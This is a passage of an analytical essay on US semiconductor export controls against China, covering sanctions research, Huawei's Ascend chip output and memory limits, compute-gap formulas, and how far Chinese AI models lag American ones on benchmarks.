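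In *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, Han, Jiang and Mei (2024) studied the Entity List instead. They combined records from both countries' patent offices with the accounts of publicly traded companies from 2000 to 2021. To measure how closely the two countries' technology was connected, they compared how often each country's patents cited the other country's patents with how often they cited domestic ones. The ratio is 1 if inventors cite foreign work as often as domestic work, and 0 if they never cite foreign work. For example, if the ratio were 0.6 for Chinese patents and 0.2 for American ones, the two systems would be partly integrated, and China would depend more on American technology than the United States would on Chinese technology.

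They then compared changes in firms' results after American sanctions with changes at unaffected firms over the same period. Firms in the sanctioned sectors and firms downstream of them became less profitable and less innovative. Firms upstream became more productive and produced more original inventions. Han and colleagues define upstream and downstream by patents rather than sales. A field is upstream if the sanctioned field's patents cite it, so upstream firms supply ideas, though many may supply goods too. A likely explanation is that sanctioned companies turned to upstream firms to replace American technology.

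*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found a similar pattern. Firms on the Entity List filed about 10 per cent fewer patents than comparable unlisted firms, or 14 per cent fewer after an adjustment for quality. Patenting rose modestly in upstream fields and fell in downstream ones. The whole decline among listed firms came from those that had worked with American inventors. That decline may not carry over to the chip rules, because a ban on selling chips doesn't in itself end joint research.

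Other researchers have found that being put on the US Entity List makes firms innovate more. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, report that it raised both patent applications and research input at companies traded on China's stock exchanges between 2017 and 2022. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, give a reason to doubt some findings of this kind. Researchers often measure research spending as a share of a firm's assets, and the assets of firms on the Entity List shrink. If a firm keeps spending 10 on research while its assets fall from 100 to 80, the ratio rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

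Hayakawa and Yang found no significant rise in research spending. They found that the Chinese government gave more subsidies to firms whose suppliers faced a presumption of denial, while firms under case-by-case review built up their inventories. Huawei, which was added to the Entity List in May 2019, is often cited as a company that responded to sanctions with more research. By Hayakawa and Yang's figures, growth in its research budget slowed from about 19 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018 to about 12 per cent a year between 2018 and 2022.

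Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, estimate that listing cuts a firm's own revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent, but has no significant effect on solvency. They had enough data on only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list. They also couldn't see whether a listed firm had moved its business into a new company, which would look like a fall in revenue, so the true losses may be smaller.

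Most of these results fit together if restrictions hurt firms that lose access to a product but spur innovation at firms that can supply a replacement. Huawei is in both positions. As a listed firm, it cannot freely buy foreign components or use foreign factories, so it should suffer. But the chip rules have also cut its customers off from Nvidia, so it also resembles the suppliers that innovated most after 2007. None of these studies measures how the 2022 chip rules affected production, and even a large rise in patents may add few working chips.

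### What limits Chinese production

The United States and its allies keep China from getting the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips, prints its finest patterns in repeated passes on older machines, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects that gap to last until at least 2030.

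Controls on other chipmaking equipment add to the difficulty. In *Investigating the Effect of the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, the South Korean research institute KIEP finds that China's imports of such equipment fell by 32.5 per cent after the October 2022 rules. Korean exports fell substantially, but Dutch exports rose.

Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is another limit. Random defects are more likely to hit a large die (a single piece of silicon) than a small one. In the simplest model,

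*share of working dies = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)*

Epoch AI gives the example of a process on which 70 per cent of phone-sized dies (137 square millimetres) work, but only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the formula gives a yield of 18 per cent for each. The Ascend 950 of 2026 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, which would yield 35 per cent. Huawei probably shrank the dies to raise the yield, although this made the chip slower. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), McGuire pointed out that, under Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chip would be less powerful than the one it already sold.

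The tightest limit on replacing foreign chips in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks in late 2024, just before American controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, is only starting to mass-produce HBM.

Huawei has adapted by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR has slower memory and handles the first stage of running a model, processing the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating the answer. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimate of Huawei's output in 2026, and the last column follows from Epoch's figures for chip speed and total compute.

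| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

More than two-fifths of this compute depends on foreign memory. Many of the 910C's dies are also foreign. McGuire writes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, which Huawei obtained in breach of the controls. Much of what is counted as domestic production in estimates of China's compute therefore came from leaked foreign components, and that production will shrink if Huawei cannot find more of them.

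Software limits how much use Chinese companies get from the chips they have. Nvidia's programming tools, called CUDA, are far more mature than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to run its models on these chips and has no current plans to train on them.

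Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Poor software seems to make training on Chinese chips slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

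### How much Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Huawei's 880,000 would be less than 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and its chips average about a seventh of the computing power.

Epoch AI projects that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028, when it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year. That projection leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which China can probably make without foreign memory. If those are included, the table suggests that Huawei could have made about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 using only Chinese memory, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. An entirely self-reliant Huawei would therefore probably make somewhat more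 than 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, unless it stops making chips with slower memory, as its published plans imply it will.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have tended to be too low. In December 2025, McGuire assumed 400,000 chips for that year in the main scenario and treated 800,000, twice the company's own target, as an aggressive assumption. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei reached the higher number. Huawei's share of total compute still stayed small because Nvidia's chips were improving so quickly.

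To estimate how much of the Chinese shortfall domestic chips have replaced, we should compare them with what China would have bought from Nvidia without the controls, rather than with Nvidia's worldwide output. If China had kept buying 20 to 25 per cent of that output, as assumed earlier, it would have obtained roughly 4.6 to 5.8 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, which implies about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from all Chinese designers. Domestic production would therefore fill a fifth to a quarter of the gap, and some of that production would have existed without the controls.

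The pattern is also visible in individual data centres. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, houses about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). In a report of 6 November, Epoch AI calculated that this is 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Its analysts use satellite images to see when buildings are finished and cooling fans are turning, then estimate the number of chips from cooling equipment, company statements and other evidence. They estimated that the Horinger site had 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and expect it to have 141,000 by early 2028.

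Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about 50% more than the 1.4 kilowatts assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that another, larger data centre in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, has 123,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips and could have 388,000 by late 2027.

### A large share of a small market

Huawei can dominate the Chinese market without making many chips, because the controls have removed most of its competition. Suppose Chinese companies used to buy 90 units of compute from Nvidia and 10 from Huawei. The controls cut Nvidia's lawful sales to 10, and Huawei doubles its own to 20. Huawei's market share rises from 10 to 67 per cent, while total supply falls from 100 units to 30.

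The real figures for 2026 look similar. Nvidia's licensed sales in its third quarter were worth about 80,000 H200s at the price assumed earlier. Even if Nvidia had sold that many every quarter, Huawei would still have about 62 per cent of the lawful Chinese market, and that market would equal only 6 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide output. A rising market share is therefore poor evidence that Huawei has replaced what China lost.

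### Beijing's own limits on imports

China's government has also restricted the supply of American chips. After discouraging purchases of the H20 in 2025, it reportedly held up imports of the H200 in early 2026 before approving some of them. With two governments involved,

*lawful imports = the smallest of what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits and what buyers order*

Suppose Washington licenses 300,000 chips, Beijing allows in 100,000 and Chinese companies want 500,000. If Washington abolished its rule, imports would still be 100,000, so the American rule alone cannot explain the shortfall of 400,000 chips. But Beijing may have imposed its limit only because it saw from the American rules how suddenly supplies could stop.

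McGuire argues that China almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips, because it was too short of compute to turn any away. The only other explanation he considers is that Beijing overestimated how much its own factories could make. Beijing may also have wanted to guarantee Huawei's sales, even if that left other companies without the compute they needed. That would be a form of shielding that favoured chipmakers over AI developers.

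The H200 is a partial test of whether Beijing was only bargaining for a better chip. If it was, it should have let companies buy as many H200s as they could once it got access to them in December 2025. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia exported 3 million H200s to China in 2026, but the third-quarter pace is about a tenth of that. American licence conditions may explain some of the difference. But if the reports of Chinese delays are accurate, protection for domestic chipmakers explains Beijing's conduct better than bargaining alone.

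An analyst who attributes every Nvidia chip missing from China to American policy will therefore overstate the effect of the controls, at least for the periods when Washington was willing to license the H20 or H200. The error is smaller for Blackwell chips, which Washington has not allowed Nvidia to sell to China.

### Whether the controls built a competitor

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has called the shift to Huawei chips a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. While Joe Biden was president, CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued more broadly that American pressure appeared to be speeding up Chinese innovation while depriving American firms of the revenue they needed to stay ahead. Its evidence included a finding that controls led Chinese firms to produce more high-quality innovations.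 Han and colleagues found such a gain only among upstream firms, while the sanctioned firms and those downstream did worse.

Defenders of the controls reply that China was already pursuing self-reliance. Han and colleagues recount in an early draft that Beijing launched its Strategic Emerging Industries programme in 2012. The Made in China 2025 plan followed, and Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018. China's dependence on American technology, as measured by patent citations, peaked around 2009 and then declined. By 2016, the Sunway supercomputer had shown that Chinese engineers could design advanced processors.

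This history shows that Beijing would have backed a domestic chip industry without the 2022 rules, but not that the industry would have grown as fast. The United States had restricted sales to Huawei since 2019, so some of China's effort between then and 2022 was already a response to American policy. Only policies from before 2019 are good evidence of what China would have done without American restrictions.

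A comparison like the one Liu and colleagues made would provide better evidence. If the controls speed up substitution, Chinese investment and sales should have grown faster in AI chips above the American thresholds than in comparable chips that China could still import. Patents could help date the change. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) links all 6.7 million invention patents produced in China to the scientific research they probably drew on, by country and year. Researchers could use these links to check whether reliance on American science fell faster after 2019 or 2022 than before, especially in the restricted fields.

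If Chinese companies cancelled orders for Huawei's Ascend chips whenever Washington let them buy Nvidia's H20 or H200, that would show that Huawei's sales depend on the controls. Epoch AI reports that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can get it, which suggests that many of Huawei's customers would switch if the controls ended. Beijing's import limits may exist partly to stop them.

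The controls have probably increased demand for Huawei's chips more than they have increased its output. Extra demand raises production only if factories can expand, and in 2026 Huawei's production is limited mainly by a shortage of memory. In the meantime, scarcity mostly raises prices. Higher profits, subsidies and practice with demanding customers could still help Huawei later, once Chinese factories have more memory and better machines.

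Some of that investment is already going into techniques that the controls don't cover well. Huawei plans to make up for SMIC's larger transistors by stacking layers of circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and expects to use the method in an Ascend chip in 2030. China can still import most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, the leading maker of one type of bonding machine, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year.

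Even so, Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up this decade. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output and could matter a great deal to China even if Nvidia stayed far ahead.

Earlier restrictions predict the direction of the Chinese response fairly well. After 2007, firms that lost access to American goods did more research and their suppliers innovated, but for years they could not fully replace the imports. The chip industry has followed a similar course since 2022. Earlier restrictions cannot predict how many chips China will make or when it will catch up, because that depends on machines and memory that export controls also restrict. If allied governments let those controls lapse while Washington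 kept its ban on finished chips, Huawei would have protected customers and the means to supply them, and the critics' argument would become much stronger.

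## How a shortage of chips affects AI capability

The United States has obtained about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, yet on most tests the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by less than a year. Critics of the chip controls point to the small gap in capability, while defenders point to the large gap in compute. The two gaps are compatible because capability grows much more slowly than compute and because a follower can use methods that the leader has already discovered.

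### Where an AI developer spends its compute

An AI developer uses compute to train models, to run experiments and to answer users. Engineers can estimate the size of a training run before it starts:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens*

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word or a piece of one). It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations; Epoch AI estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴. Each doubling of training compute tends to bring a similar, fairly small improvement, so a laboratory with half the chips ends up with a model that is only somewhat worse.

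Researchers also run many small experiments before each big training run. A laboratory that is short of chips tries fewer ideas, so a year or two later it lacks techniques it would otherwise have found. Answering users takes compute too, especially when a model reasons at length first. If demand suddenly doubles, a company has to turn some customers away or take chips from its researchers.

Chinese developers have described this shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, while Chinese teams were stretched thin and used most of their compute to meet delivery demands. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report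 on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. These admissions are believable because a company gains little by telling customers that its product is behind, but we can't tell from them how many chips the developers lacked.

The shortage may now limit serving users more than training models. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity counted in 8-bit calculations grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips, which a count of calculations does not measure. Counting H100-equivalents therefore probably understates how fast Chinese companies that cannot buy the newest chips are falling behind at serving users.

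### What efficient methods can make up for

Better methods get more capability out of the same compute, and DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only the 37 billion most relevant to each token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones. The final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed for China, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That estimate excludes staff and earlier experiments.

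By a rough comparison, AI developers became at least six times as efficient at using training compute in two years, or about 2.5 times as efficient each year (2.5² ≈ 6). OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. The version of V3 that DeepSeek released two years later scores about 137, and Epoch AI estimates that it took a sixth as much compute to train.

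American laboratories also benefit from most of that progress. DeepSeek published its main techniques, so its rivals could adopt them. At any given moment, a shared improvement does not help a country with fewer chips catch up, because the leader gains just as much. The target can offset a shortage only with an advantage that the leader lacks.

One pair of models is weak evidence of such an advantage. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning model of July 2025 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b of August 2025 used nearly the same training compute, and the Chinese model scores 145 to the American model's 140. But OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for free and kept its stronger models for paying customers, so this pair is a poor test of the best American engineering.

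### A formula for the lag

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of g every year. The target has 1/k as much, but uses each unit e times as efficiently. The target then performs like a leader with e/k of today's compute, which is what the leader had some years ago. The number of years follows from how fast the leader grew:

*lag in years = ln(k ÷ e) ÷ ln(g)*

If the leader's compute quadruples each year (g = 4), a target with a tenth of the leader's compute (k = 10) and the same efficiency (e = 1) lags by 2.30 ÷ 1.39, or about 1.7 years. If the target is three times as efficient as the leader (e = 3), the lag falls to about 0.9 years.

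The right value of g depends on which measure of compute one uses. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The world's total stock of AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). Growth has since slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, close to the 2.6-fold growth in capacity over the past year.

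| What is growing | g | Lag if k = 10, e = 1 | Lag if k = 10, e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models since 2010 | 4.1 | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| World stock of AI compute since 2022 | 3.3 | 1.9 years | 1.0 years |
| 8-bit capacity over the past year | 2.6 | 2.4 years | 1.3 years |

The most recent figure, 2.6, is the best guess for late 2026. It assumes that the leading American developers' compute grows at the same rate as everyone's, which may be slightly too low because the American share is rising. Slower growth produces a longer lag because the more slowly the leader's compute grows, the longer ago it had a tenth of today's amount.

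The formula also assumes that k stays constant, that the target can bring its chips together as easily as the leader can, and that nothing else affects capability. Its weakest assumption is that methods stand still. A Chinese laboratory in 2026 uses the methods of 2026, whereas an American laboratory with the same compute two years earlier had to use the methods of 2024. If the methods available to both sides improve by a factor of a each year, then

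*lag in years = ln(k ÷ e) ÷ ln(g × a)*

With g = 2.6 and a = 2.5 (the yearly improvement estimated from GPT-4 and V3), the lag for k = 10 and e = 1 is 1.2 years, half of what the simpler formula gives.

### The gap in compute

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which makes k about 7. According to the same analysis, the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

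These shares are based on where chips are located, so a server that Alibaba rents in Malaysia doesn't count as Chinese. Including ChinaTalk's estimate of rented chips would lower k to about 5. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* also implies a k of 5 for early 2025, from American and Chinese shares of 75 and 15 per cent in its sample of large machines. For a developer that had to train at a single site, k would be much higher, at about 14, because Huawei's Horinger data centre has 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one.

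If k is between 5 and 7 and Chinese developers have no extra efficiency, the amended formula predicts a lag of 10 to 13 months.

### The gap in capability

American developers have made every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, which put it about eight months behind. The scores are imprecise, and Epoch AI's interval for V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers about five months of progress.

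A more recent comparison covers open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. Many of the strongest are Chinese. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports a four-month lag for January to May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI measured the lag from the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Statistical noise shortens a lag measured this way, because a leader that is only slightly better doesn't count as ahead. Epoch AI also reports an average gap in score of 8 points, which would be nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

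The US government has its own evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the Commerce Department. CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task that best fit the results, assuming that

*chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))*

It can then look up when an American model first matched the ability of a Chinese one. The table gives results for DeepSeek's V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

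| Chinese model | Release | American model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, hacking tasks | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |

In DeepSeek's own test results, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates differ because they chose different tests. On one public mathematics competition, V4 scored 97 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private programming test, V4 scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78, and on a mostly private test of abstract reasoning, 46 against 79. Over CAISI's whole set of tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times V4's. CAISI has an interest in the result, since the Bureau that writes the chip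 rules belongs to the same department. But it chose its tests before it had the results, and developers can't prepare a model for tests they haven't seen, so its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released in July 2026, divided observers even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. That ranking is based on which of two results people prefer. But The Decoder reported that K3 solved about 39 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved nearly 90 per cent.

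CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested K3 only on hacking. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

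The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the overall lag was at least four months, with a median guess of six. K3 ranked third in the world on one widely used index in July but fell to ninth by September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

The gap is much smaller by some headline measures. Stanford University's AI Index found in 2026 that it had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 per cent in March (reported in Business Today, 2026). A percentage lead is hard to interpret without knowing how fast scores rise. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scores only 21 per cent higher than the original GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier.

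A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for mid-2026, though it excludes any models that American laboratories have not released. Each month of lag also represents a larger gap in capability than it used to. On Epoch AI's index, models that don't reason at length have improved by about six points a year, so a seven-month lag equals about 3.5 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, it equals about eight.

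### Copying as an explanation for the small lag

The measured lag of six months is shorter than the 10 to 13 months that the amended formula predicts from the compute gap. To match it, e would have to be between 2 and 3. Chinese engineers may be getting two to three times as much out of each chip, but e also includes the effects of everything the formula leaves out, including any help from American models.

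In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. Those answers contain the results of experiments and training runs that the developer did not have to pay for. ABC News reports that the US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation", and Mowshowitz calls K3 "somewhat distilled".

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weak results on hacking. American companies block many requests for help with hacking, so there are fewer such answers to copy. But training aimed at well-known public tests would produce a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so uneven results don't prove copying.

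If copying explains most of the small lag, China's position is weaker than its test scores imply. A developer that mainly copies has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect the model's answers and train on them. It can follow closely but cannot get ahead, whereas a more efficient developer could overtake the leader if it got enough chips. The copier's lag depends more on how quickly American companies release models and how well they guard them than on how many chips it has. Chip controls could therefore deepen China's shortage for some time with little effect on the lag.

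We can tell these apart by seeing whether Chinese models fall further behind, with the same number of chips, when American companies get better at blocking distillation. If they do, distillation accounted for much of the models' earlier performance.

### The turn to open models and efficiency research

Chinese developers may also have reorganised their work around the shortage. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by counting forks on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to use or change it.

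They measured forks in the weeks around four American policy events: the chip control packages of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which mainly subsidised American chip factories. To account for general growth in activity, they compared projects related to language models with other projects, and Chinese programmers with American ones.

Around these events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese programmers and by 0.012 among Americans. The difference of 0.131 amounts to one extra copy of each project about every eight weeks. The difference was largest around the events that directly restricted access to advanced compute.

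The study has a serious weakness: Jin and colleagues inferred nationality from the time of day, counting any fork up to hour 17 as Chinese and any later one as American. If they used universal time, as GitHub's public records do, the Chinese window covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. Some of the response attributed to China may therefore have come from programmers outside China.

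Other events could also have caused the rise. DeepSeek published V3 about three weeks after the December 2024 controls, within the study's five-week window. Programmers would have rushed to copy related projects even without the new controls.

Jin and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of AI papers from 2022 to 2025 for work on saving compute, such as compressing models or running them on phones. After the October 2022 controls, the number of such papers from China rose relative to the number from the United States. However, they compared counts rather than shares, and Chinese AI publishing was growing rapidly in every area. They claim only an association between the controls and the shift towards openness, which is all their evidence supports.

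Regardless of the GitHub data, open release suits a developer with too few chips. Once the developer publishes a model's weights, a customer in Brazil can run the model on its own servers, so the developer doesn't need to supply the compute. Outsiders also improve the models. Jin and colleagues studied a public leaderboard of 1,981 open models and found that the best versions adapted by other users repeatedly matched or beat the original releases, especially among small models. But the developer gives up income, because customers who run a model themselves may pay nothing for it.

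### Why nobody can observe China without controls

To measure the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know how China would have done without them. Economists often estimate this by combining data from similar countries, but no country resembles China closely enough. Access to chips alone doesn't bring a country close to the leaders in AI. France can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scores 135 on Epoch AI's index, while R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released four months earlier, scores 139.

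Comparing China before and after October 2022 doesn't work well either. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first rule, and companies everywhere then wanted far more chips. Chinese companies had also stockpiled chips, which delayed the effects, though a stockpile quickly becomes small relative to the leader's compute. If the leader's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a stockpile that matches it today will equal only 15 per cent of the leader's compute in two years. The rules also kept changing, so a model released in 2026 may depend on chips that its developer bought under three or four different sets of rules.

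Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, attributes Chinese laboratories' lack of compute to limited capital as well as to the export controls. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The chip shortage could itself cause some of that revenue gap by limiting how many customers the Chinese companies can serve.

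China might also have struggled to find enough chips at any price. Chip production became the main limit on the growth of AI compute in 2026, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026). When factories are already making all they can, a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to another buyer, often in the United States. The controls then widen the compute gap between the two countries by reducing China's supply and adding to that of the United States.

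The estimated effect of the controls depends heavily on these unknowns. Out of every 100 units of compute, the United States has 72 and China has 10. Suppose that without controls China would have bought 20, and that the extra 10 would have come from American buyers. Then k would be 62 ÷ 20, or 3.1, and the amended formula would attribute about five months of the lag to the controls. If China could have afforded only 13 units, k would be 69 ÷ 13, or 5.3, and the controls would account for about two months. Both figures are plausible, and nothing observable in 2026 rules out either one.

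Researchers may get better evidence from differences between Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule on remote access affects companies that rent American chips abroad much more than companies that rely on Huawei's chips. If the first group's models lose ground relative to the second group's during 2027, the size of the change would give an estimate of how much the lost compute affected capability. The estimate would require that the two groups had been improving at similar rates beforehand, and copying between companies would make it less reliable.

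### What each side expects to happen next

Defenders of the controls consider compute the most important ingredient of AI and attribute the small lag to gaps in enforcement. The American developer Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" in its essay *2028*, which is about the AI race with China. It urges Washington to tighten them and disrupt distillation, and warns that Chinese developers will otherwise compete close to the frontier by 2028. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in this policy.

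Critics can cite the same small lag as evidence that better engineering makes up for a shortage of chips. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded after K3's release that China had caught up. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance and waste a chance to keep China dependent on American compute.

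*Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026 by two analysts at the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates the effects of looser and tighter policies on the compute gap, which is the ratio of all AI compute in the United States to all that is available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. It estimates that strictly enforcing rules against smuggling and renting, and ending H200 licences, would double the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. Under the amended formula, any doubling of k adds about four months to the lag.

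If compute matters as much as defenders believe, strict enforcement should lengthen the lag from around six months towards ten once laboratories have trained new models. Critics should expect it to stay at about six months. A wider lag on public tests alone would be weak evidence that the defenders are right, because developers can train for those tests, so the comparison should use private ones.

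Evidence from the first half of 2026 slightly favored the critics. The American share of new compute rose, yet CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months in April to six in June. But the two estimates are for different companies' models, and each has a wide margin of error. Chips bought in 2026 had also barely begun to affect the models released that spring.

The effect of export controls in 2030 depends on how much Chinese chip factories expand. Rhodium Group estimates that if they expand little, the gap would be fivefold under looser controls and 17-fold under tight ones. If they expand successfully, it would be threefold under looser controls and fivefold under tight ones. Converted into time, tight controls would add about eight months to the lag in the first case and three in the second. Small changes in the assumptions about Chinese production would shift these scenario estimates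 considerably.

People disagree about how much a lead of a few months in AI matters. Rhodium Group's analysts attribute much of this disagreement to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. They write that models that build their successors without human help are not yet possible but may be close. Being six months ahead at the right moment would matter enormously if such models gave their owner a decisive and growing lead, but much less if AI research speeds up gradually, because a country six months behind would soon have nearly everything the leader has today.

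### What sanctions research can add

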